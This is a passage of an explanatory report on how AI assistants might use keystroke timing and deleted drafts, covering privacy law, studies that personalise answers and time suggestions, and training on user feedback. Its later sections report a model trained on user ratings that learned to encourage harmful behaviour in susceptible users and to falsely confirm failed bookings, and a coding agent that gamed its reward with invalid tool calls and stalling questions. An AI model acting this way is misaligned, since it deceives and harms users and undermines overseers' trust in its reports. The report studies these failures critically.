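The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, counts data about behavioural characteristics as biometric only if the data allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. It gives biometric data special protection when an organization uses it to uniquely identify someone. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, lists "keystroke patterns or rhythms" as an example of biometric information, but only if someone uses the information, or intends to use it, to establish identity.

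| Law | Stored typing template used to identify someone | Stress score calculated from the same timings |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Biometric data | Biometric data |
| GDPR | Biometric data with special protection | Ordinary personal data in most cases |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Biometric information, treated as sensitive | Biometric information only if the company also uses or intends to use it to establish identity |

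DeepSeek's 2025 privacy policy used the phrase "keystroke patterns or rhythms", which also appears in the California law. The company may therefore have copied the legal category without collecting every kind of data in it.

The second column of the table is less settled for the GDPR than for the AI Act. TypeNet's results suggest that a few hundred keystrokes can help identify a person, so a detailed log might "allow" identification even if a company uses it only to measure stress. But Hungary's data protection authority didn't explicitly classify voice data as biometric when it ruled against Budapest Bank for analyzing emotions in customers' voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the data as ordinary personal data that needed closer scrutiny because the bank was using AI.

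The Forum also criticizes the Commission for applying the AI Act's broader definition on its own, because a recital of the Act requires that definition to be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If a court adopted the narrower definition, many emotion detectors would fall outside the ban because they can't identify anyone.

Both privacy laws give health inferences stronger protection, whether or not the typing data is biometric. The GDPR specially protects health data, and California treats information that a company collects and analyzes about a person's health as sensitive. A false inference could still do harm. The company would have to protect a record that a user probably has Parkinson's disease, even if the typing data behind it looked harmless.

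### Wiretapping claims in California

California also has a 1967 wiretapping law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which people have used to sue over websites that record typing. Munir and colleagues, who measured how many websites let other companies intercept typing, explain why the law appeals to plaintiffs. Federal law permits interception if one party to a communication consents, and the website can be that party, but Section 631 of the California law requires everyone's consent. Individuals can also sue under the California law, while newer privacy laws are enforced largely by government agencies.

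Section 631 of California's Penal Code forbids reading, or trying to learn, the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. Munir and colleagues argue that third-party scripts meet the technical criteria for wiretapping when they capture key presses and send them to another company. They don't conclude that the practice is illegal, because a court would also have to consider consent, exceptions and, in federal court, whether the plaintiff had suffered an injury that gave them the right to sue.

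In Javier v. Assurance IQ, a man filled in an online form for an insurance quote while another company's software recorded his entries, and he agreed to the privacy policy only at the end. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that the California law requires consent before the recording starts. An assistant might have the same problem if it recorded a user's first draft before displaying its notice and shared the draft with another company.

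Courts have also disagreed about when a supplier counts as a third party. In Graham v. Noom (2021), a judge dismissed a claim because the recording company was only a tool of the website, like a tape recorder. When the Javier case returned to the lower court, another judge asked instead whether the supplier was capable of using the data for its own purposes. Under that test, a replay service that could use drafts to improve its own products would be more exposed to such claims than one that could only store them for the chatbot's operator.

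Sending a draft to the assistant's own servers is harder to describe as wiretapping than sending it to an advertising company, because the assistant's operator is a party to the conversation. Someone could argue that a user who deletes a sentence never chose to communicate it, but that is a different argument from the one in these cases.

The California law protects the contents of communications, so it covers almost the opposite kind of data from the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition, which apply to biometric data. A deleted sentence clearly has contents, but the EU guidelines don't count it as biometric data. They do count a list of dwell times, but a California claim based on timings alone would probably be weak because timings convey no message.

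## Assistants that change their answers because of how a person types

An assistant could use the timing of someone's typing to pitch an answer at the right level or choose when to offer help, without identifying them or guessing at their health. Researchers have built systems that do one or the other, and some of their experiments compare typing data with sources that are easier to obtain, such as the text of the message or the user's answer to a direct question.

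### From ten rated questions to an answer

Park and colleagues' system, ExPerT, adjusts each answer to how much the user appears to know about the subject. It had to predict the self-ratings of 40 students, who asked roughly 32 questions each about chemistry, computer science and business.

Besides the question and its word-by-word typing numbers, the language model, GPT-4.1, receives the student's ten rated examples. The prompt then takes it through these steps:

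1. The model estimates a baseline, the student's usual level, from the ten examples.
2. It can then move the level by one step. A request for a definition usually moves it down, and a question about applying an idea can move it up.
3. It checks how the student typed the technical terms. Strong hesitation or many corrections there move the level down, within the same one-step limit, while steady typing leaves it alone.

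The second prompt, which produces the answer, calls for simple, concrete explanations for novices and dense, technical ones for experts.

Under the rules for choosing a level, typing can lower it but never raise it. The prompt includes this restriction to avoid overestimating people, but it means that a stiff keyboard or an injured hand can only lower someone's level. Park and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue, unfamiliar devices and motor impairments could bias the system.

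In one example, a student who rated themselves an expert asked the chatbot for "everything" it knew about two ways of scheduling tasks in an operating system. Given only the text, the model classified the student as "novice", because such a broad request resembles a beginner's. Given only the typing, it chose "proficient". Given both, it chose "expert", citing steady typing of the technical terms and an earlier question of the same kind. Since steady typing can't raise a level, the "expert" classification probably came mainly from the student's earlier ratings.

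### How much the typing added

The paper's headline is that ExPerT cut the average error by 65.7% compared with the strongest earlier method. But that method does worse than always answering "novice", whose error follows from the students' own labels. They labelled 651 questions novice, 245 beginner, 209 intermediate, 120 proficient and 45 expert, and the levels are one step apart:

- total error: 651 × 0 + 245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4 = 1,203
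- average error: 1,203 ÷ 1,270 = 0.947

| Method | Information it used | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method | Past conversations | 1.162 |
| Always "novice" | None | 0.947 |
| ExPerT, typing only | Typing and ten rated examples | 0.790 |
| ExPerT, text only | Text and ten rated examples | 0.488 |
| ExPerT, complete | Text, typing and ten rated examples | 0.398 |

ExPerT's error is still 58% lower than the constant answer's. But most of its improvement over the earlier method doesn't depend on typing, since the text-only version achieves 0.674 of the 0.764 levels gained, or 88%. In Park and colleagues' description, none of the earlier methods received the student's own ratings, so the comparison mainly shows that it helps to know how a person rated ten similar questions.

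Adding typing to the text reduced the error by 0.090 of a level, equivalent to moving the guess for one question in eleven a level closer to the student's rating. Even that may overstate typing's contribution, because the two versions had different instructions. In the complete version, the model had to start from the student's usual level and move at most one step, while in the text-only version it only had to compare the question with the examples. Starting from the usual level could improve the guesses without any typing data, since one person's ratings tend to be similar. A fair comparison would give both versions the same instructions and include a program that always guesses the student's most common rating.

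The typing data carries some information. The typing-only version beat the constant answer, and the complete version still beat the text-only one when Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. But all three are 2025 models, and a stronger model might infer more from the text, so the typing data would add less.

Leaving out the keys that students pressed and deleted before the surviving text barely raised the error, from 0.398 to 0.403, or about six more one-step mistakes in 1,270 questions. This is the closest the study came to testing discarded drafts, and it tested only the rhythm of the typing.

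The guesses were also least reliable for experts, with an F1 score of 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.57), compared with 0.86 for novices. A system that often mistakes experts for less knowledgeable users will give them explanations they don't need.

Park and colleagues found that students who rated themselves higher typed technical terms faster and more evenly. Their statistical test overstates how certain this difference is because it treated every word as a separate observation, although words from one student share that student's habits. The subject may also have affected the result, since 31 of the 45 expert questions came from the computer science task, and people who know that subject well probably spend more time at a keyboard.

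A separate test, in which all participants typed the same paragraph, suggests one reason the guesses were worse with other students' examples. Dwell times differed strongly from person to person, while the other timings differed much less. A long dwell time may therefore depend more on who is typing than on what that person knows.

### Asking the user instead

The paper also reports that ExPerT raised satisfaction by 17.5%, from 3.71 to 4.36 on a five-point scale. But the answers rated 4.36 used the level each student had just chosen, not one inferred from typing, so the result measures the benefit of asking people how much they know.

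In a follow-up test of the inferred levels, sixteen of the students rated new answers to 522 of their earlier questions. They saw three answers to each question in random order and didn't know which was which.

| Level given to the model that wrote the answer | Average satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.586 |
| Inferred by ExPerT | 3.975 |
| Reported by the student | 4.010 |

Using the inferred level produced 92% of the gain from using the students' own ratings. The difference of 0.035 was not statistically significant, but 16 people are too few to establish that the two are equal. The follow-up did not test answers based on a level inferred from text alone, so it can't show whether the typing data made anyone more satisfied. Students who called themselves intermediate gained almost nothing from reporting their level (3.66 without it, 3.67 with it), perhaps because ordinary answers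 already suited them.

These results favour asking users directly, which worked at least as well as using typing data and doesn't require recording keystrokes. The best-performing version of ExPerT also had to ask, since it needed ten ratings from the same person, about a third of the number of questions the average student asked in the whole study. Typing data would save the user a click only after those ten ratings.

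One advantage of inference is that it could follow changes in a person's familiarity without repeatedly asking about them. Some students raised their ratings as they learned, and others lowered them when they came across something unexpected. Rating their expertise before every message would soon become tiresome for users. A setting that keeps its value until the user changes it would avoid most of that effort, and the user could see and correct it. People may still misjudge themselves, but the students' ratings were related to their scores on a nine-question quiz after each task. Self-rated novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, while proficient and expert students averaged over 7.

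ExPerT's second prompt also forbids the model to mention the user's level. This kept students in the study from guessing which answer was personalized, but in a product, an expert misjudged as a novice would get a simplified answer with no way of knowing why.

### Waiting for a gap before suggesting code

Using a pause to decide when to offer help is less ambitious than using it to infer expertise. The software only has to predict whether the person will welcome an interruption. It doesn't have to determine why the person paused, which is hard to do from the pause's length alone.

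Many programming tools suggest the next piece of code, which the developer accepts or dismisses. If a suggestion appears at every key press, it usually arrives while the developer is still typing. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) compared three ways of timing suggestions in a two-month trial. Of the 25 researchers and developers invited to install the plug-in, nine used it enough to be included in the results. They first received suggestions without any delay, then with fixed delays of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the day, and finally with a delay that adapted to how they responded.

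| Timing | Suggestions | Accepted | Dismissed within 0.3 s | Suggestions per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% | 20.4 |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% | 6.5 |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% | 5.4 |

The researchers call a dismissal within 0.3 seconds a blind rejection, because the developer can't have read the suggestion. The paper's abstract reports that blind rejections fell from 8.3% to 0.36%, but the first figure is a share of all suggestions and the second a share of rejected ones. As a share of all suggestions, blind rejections fell from 8.3% to 0.3%.

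To set the adaptive delay, a language model labels each minute as "implementing" or "debugging", based on a summary of the developer's activity and the changes to the code. Its labels matched the researchers' hand labels for over 84% of 100 intervals. The delay can range from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds for implementing and from 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for debugging. The middle of each range is slightly longer than 97% of the typing intervals the researchers had measured in that state, so a suggestion normally appears only when the developer has stopped typing.

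Within the range, the delay depends on A, the share of suggestions the developer accepted in the last minute. For implementing, the published formulas simplify to:

- S(A) = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(A − 0.15))) − 1
- T(A) = 2 × [S(A) − S(0)] ÷ [S(1) − S(0)] − 1
- delay = 1.1 − 0.3 × T(A) seconds

S is a curve that is steepest where acceptance is 15%, and T rescales it to run from −1, when the developer accepts nothing, to 1, when they accept everything.

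| Accepted in the last minute | Delay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.40 s |
| 15% | 1.17 s |
| 30% | 0.93 s |
| 50% | 0.82 s |
| 100% | 0.80 s |

The delay can change by at most 0.1 seconds a minute, so it takes at least six minutes to cross the whole range. A minute with no suggestions counts as 0% acceptance, which lengthens the delay even though the developer rejected nothing.

Most of the improvement came from having any delay at all. Fixed delays tripled the acceptance rate compared with no delay, and adaptive delays added 3.2 percentage points. The evidence for that smaller gain is fragile. Al Awad and colleagues' test (p = 0.045) treated every suggestion as independent, although the suggestions were shown to only nine people. The paper also describes a session in which the developer accepted 74 of 266 suggestions. If that session belongs to the adaptive phase, as its changing delays suggest,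 developers accepted 118 of 766 suggestions in the phase's other sessions, or 15.4%, the same rate as with fixed delays.

Every developer went through the phases in the same order, so practice with the tool could explain part of the rise. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't necessarily mean more help. A delay hides suggestions that the developer would have typed past, which raises the rate even if the developer accepts no more suggestions per hour. The three phases had different lengths, and the counts don't show whether this happened. The researchers collected no user ratings, and they note that developers may accept code and rewrite it later. The clearest benefit is to the operator, whose model generated about a quarter as many suggestions for each one accepted.

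### Offers of larger help

A user can dismiss a suggested line of code in a second, but an offer to review a program or restructure a story takes longer to consider, so tools that make such offers usually wait longer before interrupting. The experimental programming assistant in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) starts with a threshold of 30 seconds of inactivity.

Some tools respond to particular actions rather than pauses. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied one such tool for five days with 15 professional developers. The tool offered to improve the code when a developer gave the AI an ambiguous instruction, rejected an AI edit, or made a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. The developers engaged with 52% of the offers that followed a commit and dismissed 62% of those that followed a rejected edit.

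Developers spent an average of 45 seconds interpreting the tool's unprompted suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for AI answers they had requested. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions fitted what the developers were doing, but it could also mean that people ask for help with harder problems. Developers rated the tool's usability 72.8 out of 100 on average. A commit marks the end of a piece of work much more clearly than a pause in typing does, and the editor can detect it without timing keystrokes.

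AToM CoWriter, a story-writing system that Yoshida and colleagues built after studying stuck writers, offers help after 20 seconds without typing. Every 30 seconds, a language model uses the text and a summary of recent behaviour to estimate what the writer is doing, such as generating ideas or revising. Another model uses that estimate to choose up to three of 14 kinds of help, including a plot outline, an alternative phrasing and a check for errors. The software prepares the suggestions in the background and announces them with a small dot. Writers can also press a button to request help without saying what kind.

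In the first of two experiments, 11 engineers each wrote two short stories, one with this system and one with only an ordinary chat window. They rated expressiveness significantly higher with the system, even after correction for multiple tests. Workload was about the same, and ratings of control and ownership didn't differ significantly. The system chose when to act and also spared people from writing a prompt, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

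In interviews, participants were less favourable about the timing. One writer found it "meddlesome" when the software acted by itself, but liked having it work in the background. Another welcomed help with phrasing but felt that unrequested ideas about the theme intruded on their territory. Some said even the dot made them feel hurried.

A fixed 20-second threshold is very unlikely to have suited everyone, because writers in the earlier study paused much longer before reporting trouble setting goals than before reporting trouble evaluating their text. A 20-second trigger comes late for many people who are evaluating, and may interrupt productive thought in those who are setting goals. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger can't distinguish a writer who is thinking from one who is stuck.

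The second experiment kept the trigger and tested whether behavioural data improved the choice of help. Ten engineers used two versions, one that chose help based on both their text and their typing behaviour, and one that used only the text. They opened 20.5% of the inline suggestions from the first version and 7.4% from the second. The difference had a p-value of 0.031 before correction for multiple tests and 0.094 after, so chance remains a plausible explanation. Most participants noticed no difference between the versions, and opening a suggestion doesn't mean it was useful. The behavioural descriptions in the model's prompt came from reports in the earlier study, and 14 of the 21 people in the two experiments had also taken part in that study, so the system might work less well for people who hadn't.

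These tools also interpret the same behaviour differently. ExPerT takes frequent corrections of a technical term as a sign that the user knows less. The coding system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) takes frequent corrections as a sign that the developer is busy, and withholds its suggestions. Yoshida and colleagues propose that a future version of their system could take repeated deletions as a sign of struggle and offer help. Each rule is reasonable for some users, but the last two would conflict if one assistant used both, because the same behaviour would lead it to offer help and to withhold it.

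### Whether a model gives the same verdict twice

ExPerT and AToM CoWriter both rely on a language model to judge the user's state. A model's answers can vary between runs on the same input, so part of any apparent change in the user may come from the model. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) measured this variation using recordings and transcripts of 15 call-centre conversations in Polish, divided into 552 segments. GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each segment four times on up to 213 measures, including ones for emotion, engagement and intention.

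For each measure, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, which compares two kinds of variation. B is the variation between different segments, and W is the variation between repeated scores of the same segment. With four runs:

- reliability of a single run = (B − W) ÷ (B + 3W)

If the four runs always agree, W is zero and the reliability is 1. If repeated scores of one segment vary as much as scores of different segments, the reliability is 0. The researchers called a measure excellent if its reliability reached 0.9, which requires B to be at least 37 times W.

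| Requirement | Measures that met it, out of 213 |
|---|---|
| Excellent in Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 |
| Excellent in GPT-4o audio | 88 |
| Excellent in Gemini 2.5 Flash | 126 |
| Excellent in all three models | 31 |
| Excellent in all three, with nearly the same scores from each | 9 |

Counts and lengths were steadier than measures that require interpretation. Emotion measures did particularly badly in the Gemini models, with only 3 of 60 excellent in version 2.0 and 4 of 63 in version 2.5. GPT-4o audio did better, although one table in the paper lists 24 excellent emotion measures and another lists 8.

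Newer models weren't always more reliable. Among measures meant to help personalize answers, 12 of 13 had excellent reliability in Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 4 of 12 did in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company that checked its detector only once could miss a loss of reliability after updating the underlying model, so Krzemińska and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring.

Averaging the four runs raised the number of measures that were excellent in all three models from 31 to 89, but the models gave nearly the same scores on only 19 of those. Averaging also requires four times as many model calls, which is a drawback for an assistant that has to respond immediately.

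A model can be consistent without being accurate. A program that rated stress by counting deletions would give the same log the same score every time, but it would also rate a calm person who makes many typing errors as stressed. Agreement between models doesn't establish accuracy either, because models trained on similar text may share a mistaken assumption. Krzemińska and colleagues state that they did not test accuracy because they consider human judgments too unstable to serve as the correct answer.

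Inconsistency does limit accuracy, though. If two runs label the same message differently, at most one of them can be right, so when runs disagree on a share d of the messages, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d ÷ 2. A detector whose runs disagreed on 20% of messages would have an average accuracy of at most 90%, and it could be much lower.

The call-centre models worked from speech and transcripts, so their scores may not carry over to typed messages and key timings. Park and colleagues also set their classifier's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, compared with 0.3 in the call-centre study. ExPerT would therefore probably give nearly the same level each time it processed the same question. If it rated an expert too low because of an unfamiliar keyboard, it would probably do so on every run.

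## Using, ignoring or forgetting typing signals

A wrong guess about a user may spoil only one answer, but the mistake lasts longer if the assistant saves the guess for later conversations or the company trains its next model on the user's reaction.

Typing signals can end up in four places. The current input is the text a model receives for one answer. A stored memory is a note that software saves and adds to later inputs. Training data is the material a company uses to adjust a model, often with a reward, a number that rates each output. The weights are the model's internal numbers, which training changes. An operator can use, ignore or forget the signals, and each option means something different in each place.

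| Place | Use | Ignore | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current input | Add pauses or deletions to the prompt | Leave them out, or train the model to disregard them | Keep no copy after the answer |
| Stored memory | Save a note such as "hesitates over chemistry terms" | Save no such note, or don't load it | Delete the note and its copies |
| Training data or reward | Count an edit or a departure as a verdict on the answer | Rate answers in some other way | Delete the logs before the next training run |
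| Weights | Let past rewards shape every later answer | Train further until the signals stop affecting answers | Retrain without the data, or attempt machine unlearning |

Deleting information from one place doesn't remove it from others. For example, a user who deletes a memory doesn't change a model that has already learned from the same chats.

### Turning behaviour into a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses it to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example in which p is the chance that the programmer accepts a suggestion:

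- accepted suggestion: 0.75
- rejected suggestion: −0.25
- no suggestion: 0
- expected reward for showing a suggestion: 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model learns to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, because below that the expected reward is negative. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

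The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 times 1.28 is 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer to dismiss, if they did similar amounts of work with both models. The reward came from key presses that accept a suggestion, and the post doesn't mention key timings.

Software can also use pauses to label training data. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the documentation of a reinforcement learning project, describes an open-source coding assistant adapted to report whether users accept its suggestions. If the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, the software records a rejection. It does the same when a programmer spends 12 seconds checking a suggestion, or when someone with a motor impairment needs that long to reach the key. A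 model trained on these labels would learn mostly from people who read and type quickly.

Users' edits to an assistant's text contain more information than a rejection does. A company can train the model to imitate the edited version, to prefer it to the original, or to avoid outputs that people edit heavily. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyzed several such methods and found that none was always best, though a combination worked best in the two domains tested. Deletions in a user's own draft don't provide this kind of feedback. Someone who changes "dizzy" to "tired" before sending a question isn't judging an answer, because the assistant hasn't given one yet.

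### When a missing click means little

People often leave a chat because the answer worked, so silence is not a reliable sign of dissatisfaction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore models satisfaction separately from the tendency to react. In this model, users copy an answer only if they are satisfied with it and inclined to copy that kind of answer.

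If p is the chance that the user is satisfied and t is the chance that they are inclined to copy, then:

- chance that the user copies the answer: p × t
- chance that a user who didn't copy it was satisfied: p(1 − t) ÷ (1 − pt)

Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with a response, and only satisfied users copy it. If 80% of satisfied users copy, as might happen with a useful piece of code, 32% of the users who don't copy are satisfied. If only 5% of satisfied users copy, as in a casual conversation, the figure is 69%, so not copying is almost no evidence of dissatisfaction.

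A log records only the copying. A 7% copying rate could mean 70% satisfaction with a 10% inclination to copy, or 10% satisfaction with a 70% inclination. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of these hidden groups are correct, but the copying rate can't establish that they are. They tested the method on three datasets of explicit ratings, simulating which satisfied users would react, so the results depend on how realistic the simulation was. The study didn't use typing data.

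### Complaints in the next message

Written complaints are clearer than silence, but they have also proved hard to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback, such as a repeated question or a correction, in the messages people sent after an answer. They labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later ones, most of it negative.

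Prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read these prompts, they found users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused. If a company rewarded its model for praised answers, it could therefore train the model to comply with such requests.

Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, using either the complaint or the original question alone. They trained two smaller models on 20,000 conversations of each kind, drawn from two collections of chats, which gave four comparisons. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 short two-part questions, using the complaint helped in three comparisons and made no real difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it lowered the score in all four, for one model from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest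 that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) later disputed the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they inserted errors into good answers and asked models to improve them. They also used 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations.

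| Test | Model | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

A separate AI judge often missed the improvement from feedback. In real conversations where only the version written with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. If other studies used similar judges, they may have underestimated the value of feedback.

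The figures for inserted errors are more reliable, because human annotators largely agreed with the software about whether an inserted error was gone (kappa 0.81) but agreed much less about real conversations (kappa 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested rewriting single answers, whereas Liu and colleagues trained models, so feedback could help with rewriting and still be hard to use for training.

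Only 47.9% of the real feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference, not correcting an error. Such feedback may belong in the assistant's memory of that person rather than in the model weights that all users share. Neither study used typing data, and pauses and deletions would be even harder to sort this way because they come without an explanation.

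### Rewards that teach manipulation

Even accurate feedback can be a bad training target. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, simulated users discussed a temptation such as drug use with a chatbot therapist, and some gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. When only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It recognized them from clues in their background descriptions, such as signs that they were easily persuaded. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error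 and rated the false answer well.

The safeguards only partly worked. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training total, barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false bookings, but the trained model then began talking users out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the changes, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they found no difference from the original model.

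The experiment had no real users or keystrokes, so it can't show how often this would happen in a product, and it applies indirectly to typing signals. If the input included a record of hesitations, a model would have one more clue about which users are susceptible, and training could link that clue to flattery without anyone intending it. Removing the record wouldn't prevent the problem, because written clues were enough to cause it in the experiment.

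Milder gaming has occurred with real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains its coding agent on people's reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The new agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often than the earlier model's, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Part of the reward came from the agent's edits, so the first figure may overlap with what the training rewarded.

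At first, the system discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, so the agent learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because the reward never penalized code it hadn't written. Cursor found both problems and changed the reward. Cursor argues that real users expose such exploits sooner than a simulation would. That is plausible for code that fails to run, but the simulated users who liked harmful encouragement wouldn't have complained about it.

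### The best cases for use

Typing signals are most useful where a wrong guess does little harm and the person can correct it at once. Timing is the clearest example, as Tab's results suggest. The user's response shows within seconds whether each prediction was right, and the system doesn't have to store any conclusion about the person.

In tutoring, predictions about individual students are weak, so grouped data may be more useful. Krzemińska and colleagues argue that measures too unstable to guide an immediate response can still reveal patterns when researchers combine them later. A teacher could learn that most of a class stops at the same exercise and rewrite that exercise, without keeping a profile of any student.

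Software could make typing more accessible by ignoring accidental repeated key presses from someone with a tremor, or by keeping a suggestion on screen longer for a slow typist. These changes respond to the typing itself and don't require inferring an illness, whereas an assistant that interprets slow typing as ignorance draws a conclusion about the user. The device can make the changes without contacting a server, and the user can set them by hand.

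### Withholding the data or training indifference

The simplest way to make a model ignore typing data is not to give it any. If the software leaves the data out of the prompt, and doesn't use it to choose the model or its instructions, identical messages get the same treatment however people typed them. An engineer can verify this by reading what the software sends.

Sometimes an assistant needs the data for a legitimate task. A writing researcher might upload a keystroke log and ask for an analysis, or an assistant with access to a record of someone's computer use might come across typing events while looking for a file. The model would then have to use the log for the task without letting it colour its opinion of the user. A company could train for this by giving the model the same message with two different typing records, A and B:

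- training loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference between the answers with A and with B

The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and λ sets how heavily a difference in answers counts. Invented typing records could supply most of the examples, so the training might not need logs from users.

Training a model to ignore typing signals is a weaker guarantee than withholding them, because a model that ignores them in the cases people have tested may not do so in others. Asking the model why it gave an answer isn't a reliable check either. Williams and colleagues found that their trained models' written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

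A better check holds the text fixed and varies the typing:

1. Collect messages on many subjects, including health, money and personal problems.
2. Pair each message with several typing records, such as fluent, hesitant and full of corrections, and also with none.
3. Generate several answers for each pair, because a model's answers vary even when the input doesn't.
4. Have judges who can't see the typing records score the answers for length, difficulty, warnings and agreement with the user.
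5. Subtract the average difference between repeated answers to the same pair from the average difference between answers to the same message with different records.
6. In separate runs, ask the model to describe the typing.

If typing has no effect, the result of step 5 should be close to zero. Step 6 is needed because a model that can't tell hesitant typing from fluent typing would also pass step 5, and might fail it after an upgrade.

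Testers need large samples to detect small effects. A tester would need about 1,100 independent answers for each typing record to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in oversimplified answers from 20% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. The records should also include unusual typists, since a model that treats only 2% of users differently could pass a test that uses only average typists.

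No published study appears to have run this test on an assistant's finished answers. Park and colleagues came closest, but they compared guesses about expertise. Williams and colleagues did something similar with text, giving their trained model two conversations that differed almost only in the description of the user's character. The model gave harmful encouragement in one and ordinary advice in the other.

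An assistant that passed the test could still judge its users. Given ten rated questions from the same student, Park and colleagues' text-only version guessed the student's expertise to within about half a level on average. A person who writes "sorry if this is a stupid question" reveals doubt however fast they type. Withholding typing data keeps a person's typing rhythm and discarded words private, but an assistant can still infer things about their knowledge, mood and health from the messages they send.

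### What each kind of forgetting removes

| Measure | Removes | Can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Never collecting | The whole typing record | Inferences from the sent text |
| Processing on the device | The raw log from the company's servers | Any conclusion the device sends |
| Coarser time stamps | Fine timing in short samples | Long pauses, deletions, and habits averaged over many messages |
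| Short retention | Old logs | Summaries, copies and models already trained on the logs |
| Deleting a stored profile | Notes that later chats would load | The logs behind the notes, and trained weights |
| Machine unlearning | Some of the model's ability to produce what it learned | Information still in the weights |

Never collecting typing signals is the only measure that leaves nothing to steal, demand in a lawsuit or reuse for a new purpose. It also rules out every benefit of the data, including those that require it to be used only briefly. As a compromise, the phone or computer could process the timings on the device to decide when to show a suggestion, then discard them.

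Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) point out in *Beyond neural data* that on-device processing has a limit, because a company can extract a sensitive conclusion on the device and then send it to its servers. A leaked stress score may do more harm than a leaked keystroke log, even though it contains less data. The paper also recommends end-to-end encryption for raw data that can't stay on the device. This prevents the company from reading the stored data, but it also prevents a model on the company's servers from using it.

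Some companies take a middle course. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, Apple handles simple requests on the device and sends harder ones to servers. The company says these servers use the data only to fulfil the request and don't let Apple read it. Another approach, federated learning, trains a copy of the model on each device and sends back only the changes to the model. *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a proposal for systems that track a person's mental state, warns that these changes can still permit inferences.

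Coarser time stamps remove less than they seem to. Suppose software rounds every time stamp to the nearest second. A key press of 0.1 seconds then usually appears to last 0 seconds, but about one press in ten straddles a rounding boundary and appears to last a full second. The average is still 0.1 seconds. For n presses, the typical error of that average is:

- √(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ √n = 0.3 ÷ √n seconds

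After the 64 key presses in the question about tiredness, the error in the average dwell time is about 38 milliseconds, which would hide most differences between two people. After 3,600 presses, or 56 such messages, the error falls to 5 milliseconds and the differences begin to show again. Rounding works much better if the software also discards key releases, because dwell times can't be calculated without them. Rounding does not protect discarded drafts, whose words are the sensitive part.

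Short retention has a similar gap, because a retention limit protects people only if it also covers what the company derived from the logs. In ChatGPT's Computer History, for example, the summaries outlast the event files they were made from.

### Whether a trained model can forget

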